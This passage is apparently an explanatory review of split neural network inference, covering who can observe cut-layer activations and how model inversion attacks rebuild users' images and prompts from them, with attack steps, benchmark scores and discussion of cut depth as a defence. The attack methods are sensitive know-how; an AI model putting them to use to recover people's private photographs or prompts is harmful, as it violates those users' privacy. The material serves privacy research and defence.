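# Partitioned neural network inference: what activations reveal at the cut layer, and how they can be protected

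## What is partitioned inference, and who can see the activations?

Partitioned inference, also called split inference or collaborative inference, means running one trained neural network on two or more machines, each of which computes a consecutive stretch of the network's layers. (Inference is using a finished network to get an answer, rather than training it.) Usually a phone, camera or other user device runs the first layers and a server runs the rest. The device keeps the photograph or written prompt and sends the server only the numbers produced by the last layer it ran. This can save time, battery and memory. However, an attacker who gets hold of those numbers can often rebuild the input from them, which casts doubt on the common belief that partitioning protects the user's data.

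A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer transforms an array of numbers using fixed coefficients (weights) learned in training, then passes the result on. A layer's output for a particular input is called its activation, though papers also use "feature", "intermediate representation" or, for language models, "hidden state". In a typical image classifier, the early layers are convolutions, which slide many small filters over the picture and output one map per filter. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small region, and fully connected layers at the end turn the result into a score for each possible label. A language model starts with a lookup table that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, often a list of several thousand numbers. A long stack of near-identical layers, called transformer blocks,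 then updates those vectors.

Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so an engineer can cut the network almost anywhere. We write f1 for the layers before the cut and f2 for the layers after it. The device computes a = f1(x) from the input x and sends a to the server, which computes y = f2(a) and returns it. The result, y = f2(f1(x)), is the same answer the whole network would give on one machine. The cut layer is the last layer of f1, whose output the device sends.

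*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) defines the scheme for a chain of n participants, each of whom receives the previous one's output, computes a few layers and passes the result along. It notes that two parts are enough for analysing an attack, with all the hostile participants from some layer onward grouped as f2 and everything earlier as f1.

### Why split a network at all

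*Neurosurgeon* (Kang, Hauswald and colleagues, 2017) is the usual starting point for work on partitioned inference. At the time, services such as voice assistants sent the whole recording or image to a data centre. The paper reports timings of this approach for AlexNet, an image classifier, and a 152 KB picture. Uploading the picture took 95 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, 180 over LTE and more than 870 over 3G, while classifying it on the server's graphics processor (GPU) took only 6, so most of the delay came from the upload. A mobile GPU could classify the picture in 81 milliseconds with no upload.

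They then looked at each layer's output size and running time. AlexNet's first convolutions enlarge the data, and the pooling layers shrink it again (by up to 4.7 times). The heaviest computation comes late, with one fully connected layer taking 45% of the running time on the mobile device. The natural place to cut is therefore between the last pooling layer and that fully connected layer. Over Wi-Fi, this cut halved the total time compared with sending the picture, and a cut in the middle of the network also saved 18% of the device's energy. Their Neurosurgeon system, which picks the cut automatically, was 3.1 times faster than the all-cloud approach on average across eight applications, and it reduced the mobile device's energy use by 59.5%.

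Those averages overstate the benefit of splitting the network. Kang and colleagues tested 48 combinations of application, network connection and mobile processor. When the goal was speed, Neurosurgeon chose a cut in the interior of the network in only one of them (AlexNet, mobile GPU, Wi-Fi). In the other 47 it ran the whole network on one side, so most of the gain came from picking the better side.

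Splitting a language model uses more bandwidth than sending tokens to a server that runs the whole model. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) split LLaMA-30B across three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. With 32 requests in a batch, each machine passed on 416 KB per step, or 13 KB per request for every new token, whereas the token's vocabulary index fits in two bytes. Moving activations between sites took 56.6% of the inference time, compared with 17.8% inside a data centre. People split language models because the model does not fit on their machine or because they want to keep the prompt local.

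Another reason to partition a network is to keep the model secret. A provider that keeps f2 on its own server never gives a customer the complete network. *Learning from Differentially Private Neural Activations with Edge Computing* (Mao, Yi and colleagues, 2018) split a face-recognition network for training so that the user could keep the face images private and the server could keep its share of the parameters private. Neurosurgeon doesn't keep the model secret, because the phone and the server both hold the complete model so that the cut can move.

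Neurosurgeon was designed to improve speed, energy use and data-centre throughput, not privacy. Partitioning is said to protect privacy because the cloud "only receives the intermediate values", as He and colleagues summarise the argument before setting out to refute it. The argument has persisted with language models. Dong, Meng and colleagues write in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that researchers proposed running the early layers locally to keep data local, and traditionally regarded internal states as impossible to reverse.

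### The new observation point

The hope is easier to judge next to the two alternatives, running everything on the device and uploading the raw input.

| Arrangement | What leaves the device | What the server's operator holds | What a listener on an unencrypted link gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything runs locally | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Raw upload | x | x, every activation, y | x and y |
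| Split network | a = f1(x) | a, every later activation, y | a, and y on its way back |

Splitting a model reveals no more about the input x than uploading x would, because the activation a is a function of x. But a user who would otherwise run the model locally, exposing nothing, now exposes a, and the loss of privacy depends on how much information about x remains in a.

Partitioned inference can expose more of the model than an ordinary cloud service, where an eavesdropper gets only inputs and outputs. According to *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025), an eavesdropper on partitioned inference can also intercept activations, which reveal some of the network's internal workings and can help an attacker build a better imitation of the model.

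### Who is in a position to look

Most research focuses on the server as the threat. He et al. assume that the user or model owner controls the device but not the cloud machine. Their server is honest but curious, meaning that it runs the protocol correctly and returns the right answer, but its operator tries to work out the input from the activations the server receives. The user would not notice this attack. The operator could also store the activations and attack them years later with better tools.

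An eavesdropper on the link could also see the activations, which is a realistic risk where small sensors send data over unprotected or badly configured connections. Another possible observer is a relay, a machine that forwards traffic between two others that cannot reach each other directly. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which volunteers each host part of a large language model. It was tested on 14 servers across Europe and North America, and used a relay protocol to reach the four that were behind firewalls. A relay that decrypts packets before forwarding them has the same access to the activations as the server, while one that only forwards encrypted packets has no more access than an eavesdropper.

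In a chain of machines, any other participant may be the attacker. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) considers an attacker who joins the network as both a server and a client. As a server, they receive the activations of every prompt that passes through their layers. As a client, they can send their own prompts and observe the activations at the same point, which gives them matched prompts and activations to learn from.

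Encrypting the connection protects against an eavesdropper but does little about the others on this list. TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, encrypts data between two endpoints, and the server is one of them. The server must decrypt the activation before it can compute f2, which works on unencrypted numbers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, attribute the threat to what the device transmits, not how it transmits it. Mao and colleagues' 2018 threat model already assumed a perfectly secure channel and a curious server. In a longer chain, the problem recurs at every hop because each machine must decrypt, compute and encrypt again.

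*Exploiting Edge Features* sketches a case in which an eavesdropper could still obtain the activations even though the link is encrypted and the device runs its layers inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that the machine's own operating system cannot read. A side channel, meaning an unintended physical or timing leak, could reveal the activations or the encryption key, though it would be too slow to leak the whole model.

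### What the attacker knows

He et al. sort attackers by what they know about f1, the device's part of the network, and later work mostly keeps their terms. A white-box attacker knows f1's structure and weights. A black-box attacker doesn't, but can feed chosen inputs into the system and collect the resulting activations. A query-free attacker has neither this knowledge nor this access, and must build a substitute for f1 from other clues, such as a guess at the architecture or data resembling the training set. He et al. also vary whether black-box and query-free attackers know the training data.

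White-box access is ordinary in many real systems. He and colleagues note that model owners commonly download a published network and deploy it unchanged, so the attacker can download it too. In Neurosurgeon, the server already holds f1. Borzunov and colleagues say that all the models they serve are openly available, so a real participant in such a network could know more than Luo and colleagues' black-box attacker does.

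### Scoring a reconstruction

He and colleagues score rebuilt images with two measures that most later papers also report. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) starts from the mean squared error, MSE: subtract the rebuilt image from the original pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. Then

PSNR = 10 · log10(MAX² / MSE)

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 for ordinary images. The unit is the decibel, higher is closer, and every tenfold drop in MSE adds 10. A rebuilt image whose pixels are typically off by 8 brightness levels out of 255 scores about 30 decibels; one that is off by 25 scores about 20. Some papers report the MSE directly, which is only comparable between papers that scale their pixels the same way.

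SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure, and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. LPIPS passes both images through a separate neural network and measures how far apart its activations are, so lower is closer. The measures can disagree. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels sharply lowers its PSNR, although the scene is still recognisable, and a sharp, plausible face of the wrong person may do well on a perceptual score. None of these measures shows whether a viewer could identify the person in the picture, which is usually what that person cares about. For text, the common score is the share of the prompt's tokens that the attacker gets right.

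### Where activations cross between parties in 2026

The clearest public cases are volunteer networks for language models, such as Petals, in which strangers own the machines that each run part of a model. Data centres also routinely split models over several machines, but one operator owns all of them.

A Petals client keeps only the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors, and other people's computers run every transformer block. (Luo and colleagues describe a client that also runs a few blocks.) The first server in the chain therefore receives vectors from a table that anyone can download. Borzunov and colleagues state that peers serving the first layers can recover the input tokens, and they advise people with sensitive data to use only trusted servers or set up an isolated network. As of November 2026, the Petals package page still warned that other people in the public network will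 process the user's data. It also advertised Llama 2, Falcon and BLOOM, models from 2022 and 2023, so it is better evidence of how such systems work than of heavy current use.

Newer systems keep the same basic design. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested its system on real volunteer machines. Every GPU publishes its current speed every second or two, and the scheduler picks the fastest available chain for each client, so the set of strangers who handle a person's prompts can change from one request to the next. In Petals, when a server drops out mid-session, the client sends all its previous inputs for that stage to the replacement at once. *Federated Attention* (2025) describes leakage as growing in proportion to the number of stages. This is right for the number of observers, but whether the tenth machine learns as much as the first is a separate question about depth.

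Evidence of adoption is weaker outside language models. Liu and colleagues write that collaborative inference has been broadly adopted in drones, systems of connected sensors and private cloud computing, but they support this with citations rather than device counts. The claim about private cloud computing is somewhat doubtful, because much of what companies now sell under similar names does not split a network.

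The "hybrid" products run each model whole, either on the device or in the cloud, so there is no cut layer and no activation in transit. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, describes Intel and Perplexity pitching a setup that runs some tasks on the PC and sends harder ones to a cloud model. Apple does much the same through its operating system, sending complex tasks to its own cloud. Perplexity's Mac app also divides single jobs. According to AppleInsider's *Perplexity for Mac claims to split up AI tasks to preserve privacy* (2026), it is meant to detect sensitive information and process it locally while the cloud handles the rest. The privacy risk is that the software misjudges which parts are sensitive and sends them to the cloud as plain text, which the provider can read without having to reconstruct it.

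## How can an image be rebuilt from an intermediate activation?

Suppose a layer has weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and its input is x = (2, 1). Each output is the sum of the entries of x multiplied by the matching entries of one row, so the activation is (2, 1, 3). An attacker who knows the weights can read x directly from the first two outputs. The third is their sum and adds no information.

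Now suppose the layer has only the row (1, 1). The activation is the single number 3, so the attacker learns only that the two inputs add up to 3. The input could be (2, 1), (0, 3), (1.5, 1.5) or any other pair with that sum. To pick one, the attacker needs a prior, an advance expectation about which inputs are likely. An attacker who expects neighbouring values to be similar would pick (1.5, 1.5), which is wrong but close. One who has noticed from many past inputs that the first number is usually twice the second would pick (2, 1), which is exactly right, but would also pick (2, 1) if the true input were (0, 3).

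Real image networks contain both kinds of layer. In the small classifier that He and colleagues attacked, the first convolution is like the three-row layer. It turns a picture of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) into 64 maps, which together hold about twenty times as many numbers. Other operations lose information. A ReLU, which follows most convolutions, replaces every negative number with zero, and pooling shrinks the maps. After enough of these operations, many slightly different pictures produce almost the same activation.

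An attack has to find images whose activations match the observed one, then use a prior to choose among them. Most of the progress between 2019 and 2026 came from better priors.

### The attacks of 2019

He et al. tested their attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Their network had six convolutions followed by two fully connected layers, and they cut it after the first, fourth and sixth convolution. They designed one attack for each level of attacker knowledge.

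The white-box attacker uses the weights of f1, the device's layers, to solve for the image directly:

1. Start with a uniformly grey image x′.
2. Run x′ through f1 and measure the squared distance between the result and the observed activation a.
3. Add a penalty for roughness.
4. Work out how a small change to each pixel would change this total, and shift every pixel a little in the direction that lowers it.
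5. Go back to step 2, 500 times for an early cut and 5,000 times for a late one.

In symbols, the attacker minimises

‖f1(x′) − a‖² + λ · TV(x′)

TV is the total variation. Each pixel contributes the square root of the sum of its squared brightness differences from the neighbours below and to the right, and TV is the total over the whole image. It is low for smooth areas and does not heavily penalise a few sharp edges, so it favours images whose neighbouring values are similar, as the prior in the toy example did. The weight of this prior is λ. He et al. used a larger λ for later cuts, where the activation determines less of the image.

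Images rebuilt from the output of the first convolution had an SSIM of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect copy. The score fell to 0.694 after the fourth convolution and 0.163 after the sixth. He and colleagues treated anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

The black-box attacker can only query f1, as a server operator could by installing the same app on their own phone. They feed in many images, record the activation of each, and train a new network to predict each image from its activation. This inversion network approximates the inverse of f1, but its design need not resemble f1's. Once trained, it rebuilds a user's image in a single pass instead of thousands of steps.

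The query-free attacker has f2, the server's part, and some labelled images similar to the ones the model's owner trained on. They train a surrogate g for f1, adjusting g until f2(g(x)) gives the right label for each image x. Then they run the white-box attack on g as if it were f1. The weakness is that training g only to produce correct labels doesn't force its activations to match those of f1 number by number.

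The table gives the SSIM that He and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 for a selection of these attackers.

| Attack | What the attacker had | After convolution 1 | After convolution 4 | After convolution 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Weights of f1 | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Inversion network | Queries, the original training images | 0.999 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Inversion network | Queries, other images of the same kind | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
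| Inversion network | Queries, random noise as images | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| Surrogate | f2, the original training images, f1's layer design | 0.910 | 0.175 | 0.042 |
| Surrogate | f2, other images of the same kind, a guessed design | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

An attacker who could query the model gained surprisingly little from also knowing its weights. The inversion network matched or beat the optimisation attack at every cut, as long as it had suitable images to learn from. Other images of the same kind worked nearly as well as the exact training images.

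Knowing what kind of images to expect helped a lot, but only at the later cuts. After the first convolution, an inversion network trained only on random noise did as well as any other, because the activation nearly determined the image. After the fourth, that network's score dropped from about 0.68 to 0.29. Losing query access reduced the attacks' scores most. Every surrogate attack scored below 0.3 after the fourth convolution, and even after the first, an attacker who guessed the model's design and used different images scored only 0.155.

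He et al. therefore recommended training the model on data whose distribution the attacker doesn't know and restricting who can query it, but later attacks weakened both defenses.

### Learning from the victims' own activations

*Ginver* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a collection of similar images by training the attack on activations that users had already sent to the server, without the images that produced them.

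The inversion network G takes a user's activation a and outputs an image. The attacker can't compare this image with the original, so they run it through f1 and compare the resulting activation with a. Then they adjust G to reduce the difference, with a total-variation penalty to suppress noise. A white-box attacker can calculate the adjustment exactly. A black-box attacker estimates it by making 50 copies of the output image with tiny random changes, querying f1 on each copy, and seeing which changes bring the activation closer to a.

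Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity faces that they converted to 64 by 64 greyscale. In the black-box version, the SSIM stayed above 0.8 on both datasets for a cut after the fourth activation layer (a ReLU), and the rebuilt images became unclear only at the last activation layer. In the white-box version, the median SSIM at the last cut was still 0.703 on CIFAR-10 and 0.651 on FaceScrub. The trained network rebuilt 100 CIFAR-10 images from that cut in 0.68 seconds, compared with 445.56 seconds for He and colleagues' optimisation attack. This speed makes it much more practical to attack everybody's images instead of one person's.

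The black-box version of Ginver needs 50 queries for each image at every training step, so an attacker who can only watch traffic can't use it. The paper calls Ginver generative because the trained network also works on activations outside its training data. Ginver contains no pretrained image generator, and its only built-in prior is still smoothness.

### Image generators as priors

Smoothness is a very weak description of a photograph. An image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, is a much stronger one because it has learned regularities such as where the eyes sit in a face. Attackers have used two main kinds of generator.

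A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image and is trained alongside a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real photographs. To use a GAN as a prior, the attacker adjusts these numbers instead of pixels, looking for an output whose activation matches a, so every candidate is a realistic picture. According to Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, a 2023 attack called GLASS introduced this idea to partitioned inference.

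The drawback is that there may be no list of numbers that produces exactly the right face. Qiu and colleagues' attack, progressive feature optimisation, gets around this by also adjusting values inside the generator, which is a chain of blocks. Early blocks control the overall appearance and later ones the fine detail. The attack finds the best input list, then adjusts the output of each block in order. It limits how far each adjustment can move from what the block produced on its own, since without a limit the images drift away from realistic faces.

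They attacked ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on 64-by-64 photographs of celebrities, and trained the generator on photographs of different celebrities from the same collection. At the deepest of their three cuts, the SSIM was 0.310 for He and colleagues' optimisation attack, 0.636 for GLASS and 0.697 for progressive feature optimisation. The two attacks that used a generator therefore did much better than the one that relied on smoothness alone. But He and colleagues' simple inversion network, which has no generator, scored 0.642 at the same cut, slightly above GLASS. A network trained on enough faces seems to learn a useful prior by itself.

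The attack also depends on white-box access. When the attacker could only query f1, PSNR at the shallowest cut dropped from 33.1 decibels to 19.3. It is slow too, taking 20,000 optimisation steps.

The other kind of generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and makes a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) steers this process with the stolen activation. At each step, the attacker runs the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image through f1, measures how far the result is from a, and adjusts the next step to reduce that distance. The attacker uses the clean estimate because f1 was trained only on clean images and gives unreliable results on noisy ones.

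GLASS needs a generator suited to the target, such as a face generator for faces, while DRAG used one general-purpose model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, for all images. Lei and colleagues tested DRAG with white-box access to CLIP and DINOv2, two large, publicly available image encoders. They report better reconstructions than three earlier optimisation attacks, including GLASS, but they tested only ten images from each of three datasets.

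### Attacks that train once and only need queries

DRAG and progressive feature optimisation repeat a long search for every image. The most practical recent attacks avoid this by combining a generator with the inversion-network approach, in which the attacker queries f1, collects pairs of images and activations, and trains only once.

In *DIA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained their own diffusion model on 40,000 pairs of images and activations to turn noise into a reconstruction of the image that produced a given activation. They attacked a network with the same layout as He and colleagues' (six convolutions, two fully connected layers) and reran the 2019 inversion network for comparison. After the fourth convolution, DIA reached an SSIM of 0.939 and a PSNR of 31.8 decibels, compared with 0.685 and 23.4 decibels for the inversion network.

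A generator that only made up plausible detail would not score 32 decibels in a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original, so the activation must have contained detail that the 2019 inversion network failed to extract. After the sixth convolution, the score rose only from 19.5 to 19.8 decibels. Either the detail was gone by that layer or DIA also failed to extract it, and this result can't distinguish the two.

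DIA's results depend heavily on how the activation is fed into the diffusion model. Chen and colleagues run the activation through a companion network and attach its output at each level of the diffusion model, position by position. When they replaced this with cross-attention, the standard way image generators take in a text prompt, the SSIM after the fourth convolution fell from 0.939 to 0.513. This makes sense if much of the useful information lies in where each number sits in the activation's maps. DIA also worked very well on a small vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Its SSIM was 0.985 after the third of the transformer's twelve blocks and 0.955 after the ninth.

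Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, cut the number of pairs to 4,096. Their attack, FIA-Flow, works in the compressed space of an image autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one (the encoder) shrinks a picture to a much smaller array and the other (the decoder) expands it again. It has two stages:

1. An alignment network converts the activation into an array in this compressed space, as close as possible to what the encoder would produce from the original photograph. Decoding this array gives a blurry picture.
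2. A refinement network, built on Stable Diffusion 2.1, shifts the array towards those that real photographs produce. It does this in a single step, because it starts from a rough version of the right answer instead of from noise. The decoder then turns the result into the final image.

Ren and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, against AlexNet, ResNet-50, a Swin transformer, the object detector YOLO11n and DINOv2. They cut ResNet-50 in each of its four stages. From the earliest stage to the last, the rebuilt pictures had a PSNR of 30.0, 29.7, 26.3 and 20.3 decibels, and an ordinary classifier labelled 71.3%, 71.0%, 69.8% and 36.8% of them correctly.

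With only 128 pairs, reconstructions from the last-stage cut still reached 19.0 decibels and 27.7% correct labels. This weakens the case for restricting queries, since an attacker could collect 128 pairs through normal use of the product.

*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) builds on FIA-Flow and presents reconstruction as a useful capability as well as an attack. For instance, when a camera sends only activations, a security operator might want to see the picture behind an alert, or a server might need the picture to run a new vision model.

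An activation usually fits many images, so this attack describes the whole set of possibilities before choosing one. A network called FUN predicts the average compressed array of the images that share the activation. It also predicts the spread around that average, including how neighbouring values vary together, because an edge in a slightly different place changes several neighbouring values at once. A second network, called FIT, draws a random starting point from this distribution and moves it step by step to a realistic image. FIT uses the activation at every step, whereas FIA-Flow uses it only to produce the starting point. Each random draw gives a different picture for the same activation.

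Perera and colleagues trained on 68,410 pairs at 512 by 512 pixels and tested five modern networks: ConvNeXt, a Swin transformer, DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder. They retrained the competing attacks under the same conditions. Their method had the best LPIPS on all five networks, from 0.154 to 0.197, while FIA-Flow, run in its usual single step, scored 0.176 to 0.218. The paper doesn't name the cut layers, so these scores can't be compared by depth with the ResNet-50 results above.

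### Which details are real?

An image rebuilt by one of these attacks combines detail determined by the activation with detail added by the generator. Both kinds of detail look equally sharp, and the attacker has no original image to check them against.

They can check the picture by running it through f1 and comparing the new activation with a. If the two differ a lot, something in the picture is wrong. A match is only weak evidence that the picture is right, because wrong pictures can produce the same activation. In the toy example, (0, 3), (1.5, 1.5) and every other wrong answer on the line produce an activation of 3.

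Another check, which Perera and colleagues' method allows, is to generate several pictures from the same activation and compare them. Any detail that varies is a guess, but one that stays the same may be a guess too. For example, the toy attacker who believes that the first number is always twice the second will answer (2, 1) every time, even when the truth is (0, 3).

Changing the generator is more informative, because detail determined by the activation should survive the change. Qiu and colleagues replaced the generator trained on their celebrity collection with one trained on FFHQ, a different set of faces. At the shallowest cut, PSNR fell only from 33.1 to 31.9 decibels. At the deepest, it fell from 21.8 to 18.9, and SSIM fell from 0.697 to 0.537. So a noticeable part of the apparent success at the deep cut came from using a generator already suited to the victims' images.

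This matters most where a small visual difference changes the meaning. Suppose a camera photographs a car, and the activation preserves the position of the number plate and the rough darkness of each character, but not the few pixels that separate a 3 from an 8. A smoothness prior would produce a smudge, and a viewer would know they couldn't read the plate. A good generator would probably produce a crisp plate with either a 3 or an 8. The same can happen with faces. The activation might preserve the pose, hair and skin tone but not the exact shape of the nose and eyes, which the generator would fill in with features common in its training data. The result could look like a clear photograph of someone else. This problem would affect a security operator using the technique to check an alert as well as an attacker.

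A rebuilt picture can leak private information even when some of its detail is invented. On ConvNeXt, Perera and colleagues found that CLIP, a model unconnected to the attacked network, assigned the rebuilt picture and the original to the same class in 80.6% of cases. An attacker could learn that a photograph shows a hospital bed, for example, even if the pattern on the sheets is wrong.

### What PSNR and LPIPS each miss

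Blurry reconstructions tend to score higher on PSNR than sharp guesses. Suppose the toy activation is 3 and the attacker knows that the input is either (2, 1) or (1, 2), with equal probability. If they answer with the average, (1.5, 1.5), the squared error is always 0.5. If they pick one of the two at random, the error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1. The average scores better even though it is never the right answer. Random picking also doubles the expected squared error for any other set of possibilities, a loss of 3 decibels of PSNR, if the attacker picks each one with its true probability. An inversion network trained to minimise squared pixel error learns to output roughly the average of the possible images, so its pictures are blurry wherever those images differ.

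PSNR can miss large gains in how recognisable a rebuilt image is. For ResNet-50's last stage, Ren and colleagues compared the full FIA-Flow attack with a version that stops after alignment and skips refinement. PSNR was almost identical, at 20.31 decibels for the full attack and 20.36 for the shortened one, but the classifier recognised 36.8% of the full attack's images and only 4.4% of the shortened one's. Running the refinement for ten steps instead of one lowered PSNR by about a decibel, but the share of images in which a vision-language model found the same main object as in the original rose from 18.0% to 38.3%.

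The table gives Perera and colleagues' results on ConvNeXt, where the measures diverged. FeatInv is an earlier diffusion attack that they retrained for the comparison. MUSIQ, where higher is better, rates how good a picture looks without comparing it to an original. LPIPS, where lower is better, does show a difference (0.397 for the full attack against 0.643).

| Attack on ConvNeXt | PSNR | LPIPS | MUSIQ | Same CLIP class as the original |
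|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA-Flow, alignment stage only | 21.79 | 0.431 | 50.44 | 45.1% |
| FIA-Flow, one step | 21.86 | 0.201 | 66.51 | 77.5% |
| FeatInv | 15.17 | 0.346 | 71.94 | 72.4% |
| Perera and colleagues | 20.78 | 0.171 | 68.27 | 80.6% |

FeatInv produced the best-looking images but the least accurate ones by PSNR, so a rebuilt image's appearance is poor evidence of its accuracy. Perera and colleagues' method had a lower PSNR than the alignment stage alone, but it did far better on LPIPS and was nearly twice as likely to preserve the class.

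LPIPS relies on a network trained for general image recognition, so it is good at detecting missing texture but much less suited to detecting that a 3 has become an 8. Averaging over a whole picture can also hide errors in a small region, and the region that matters for privacy is often small. If a face fills a twentieth of a street scene, an attack can rebuild the road and buildings almost perfectly, get the face completely wrong and still score well. An attack that rebuilds the face accurately but gets the rest wrong can score badly.

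A better test would measure whether the attacker gets the information they want. For faces, that means checking whether a face-recognition system matches the rebuilt picture to the right person, and how often it matches the wrong one. For documents or number plates, it means counting the correctly rebuilt characters. Qiu and colleagues scored their rebuilt faces only with the usual similarity measures. Ren and colleagues came closer by using a vision-language model to compare descriptions of the original and rebuilt pictures, but it checks only whether both show the same main object, so photographs of two different women at a desk could easily pass.

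## Does cutting the network deeper protect an image?

When He et al. moved the cut to later convolutions, the images they reconstructed got worse each time, so the natural advice is to cut late. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that the first layers keep most of the input, while deeper layers send features geared to the network's decision, from which the input is harder to reconstruct. A theorem supports this advice, but it guarantees much less than would be needed to justify it.

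### What the theorem promises

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a user's photograph X is equally likely to be any of eight pictures. The attacker then starts with H(X) = 3 bits of uncertainty, enough for three yes-or-no questions. Suppose also that the first layer outputs one activation for pictures 1 and 2, another for 3 and 4, and so on. An attacker who observes this activation, Z1, can narrow the choice to one pair, which leaves 1 bit: H(X|Z1) = 1. The mutual information is the amount of uncertainty the activation removed:

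I(X;Z1) = H(X) − H(X|Z1) = 2 bits

The second layer receives only the first layer's activation, Z1, so it cannot separate two pictures to which the first layer gave the same activation, and it may merge more. By the data processing inequality, I(X;Z1) ≥ I(X;Z2) ≥ I(X;Z3), and so on. An attacker who holds an early activation and knows the remaining layers can compute the late activation, so the early one is always at least as useful.

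The inequality sets no minimum loss per layer, because its two sides can be equal. A layer that maps every picture to a different activation loses no information, and after fifty such layers an attacker would still have enough to work out the exact picture. The inequality also concerns what an activation contains, not how well a particular attack extracts it, so an attack score that falls with depth may reflect lost information or a weak attack.

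### Inverting one block at a time

Dong, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, showed that weak attacks explained a good part of the drop. They reasoned that undoing a long stack of layers in one go is hard, but undoing a single block is fairly easy. Their attack, divide-and-conquer inversion (DCI), needs the weights of f1 but no real images. It works as follows:

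1. Make 10,000 synthetic images. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the average and variance of each layer's values over the training data. The attacker starts from random images and adjusts them until they produce similar averages and variances.
2. Train a small network to undo the first block of f1.
3. Train another to undo the second block, and tune it so that the two together return the original image.
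4. Continue block by block. At each stage, run the rebuilt image through f1 again and penalise any difference from the original's activations at every layer.

An attack on RepVGG-A0, an image classifier with 22 convolution blocks, rebuilt ImageNet photographs from the outputs of its layers. The pictures rebuilt from the fifth block's output showed even the small knobs on an oscilloscope. Their quality barely changed between the 8th and the 16th block, so a device that ran those eight extra blocks would have gained almost no protection. Viewers could still tell what kind of object a picture showed when it was rebuilt from the 22nd block's output. After the final fully connected layer, only the picture's main colour could be recovered. On the deeper ResNet-50, the rebuilt images were still recognisable after 42 convolutions.

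Under the same no-real-data conditions on RepVGG-A0, He and colleagues' optimisation attack reached a PSNR of 10.9 decibels, while DCI reached 18.8. A developer who tested a cut only with the older attack would have badly overestimated its safety.

DCI rebuilt images slightly better from RepVGG's third layer than from its second. RepVGG is a plain chain at inference, so by the data processing inequality, the third layer's output can't contain more information about the input than the second's. More likely, the third layer rearranged the remaining information into a form that the attack could use more easily. Dong and colleagues suggest instead that the third layer may enhance some information.

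### Why the type of network matters

Many image networks have residual connections, which add a block's input to the result of its computation. A block that receives u outputs u + g(u), where g is that computation. When g(u) is small compared with u, u can be approximately recovered from the output, and the image can still be recoverable after many such blocks.

Liu and colleagues tested how the depth of the cut affects image reconstruction in IR-152, a residual network with about fifty blocks, using CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained an inversion network for each cut. Images rebuilt from block 25 and from block 48 had the same PSNR, 22.15 decibels, so running 23 more blocks on the device did not make the attacker's reconstructions worse by this measure.

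On ResNet-50, a later cut sometimes helped the attacker. The squared pixel error fell by 38% between layers 19 and 21. This doesn't violate the inequality, because layer 19 is inside a residual block, and a skip connection carries the block's input around it to layer 21, which adds it back. A device that cut the network at layer 19 would also have to send that input for the server to finish the computation, so the attack on layer 19 used only part of what a real attacker would see.

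Vision transformers keep image detail for a different reason, which is that they usually keep one vector per patch, called a patch token, from the first block to the last. Liu and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 256 patch tokens and one extra token that gathers information for classification. Their attack rebuilt images accurately even from the last layer. Given only the extra token, it did about as poorly as on the late layers of convolutional networks. A device that ran all six layers could send only that token, provided the final classifier uses nothing else. At any earlier cut, the server also needs the patch tokens.

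How a network was trained also affects how much a deeper cut protects an image. *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) compared two networks with the same twelve-block design on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 was trained on labelled images. A decoder trained on a quarter of ImageNet's training images reconstructed its inputs with an average SSIM of 0.70 over eleven cuts. MAE-B/16 first learned to fill in hidden patches of images, and then only its last block and classifier were adjusted for labels. Its reconstructions stayed almost equally good at every depth. This makes sense because filling in patches rewards a network for keeping visual detail.

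Dong and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that a ResNet-50 trained without labels revealed more detail than one trained with them. This is awkward for system designers, because one of the better reasons to put such an encoder on a device is that it can serve many different tasks on the server.

### Cutting where features turn into decisions

If depth itself does not protect an image, designers need another way to choose the cut. Liu and colleagues propose looking for the point where activations change from representing the individual image to representing its class. They call these two kinds of activation feature-level and decision-level, respectively, and they call the region where the change happens the Golden Partition Zone.

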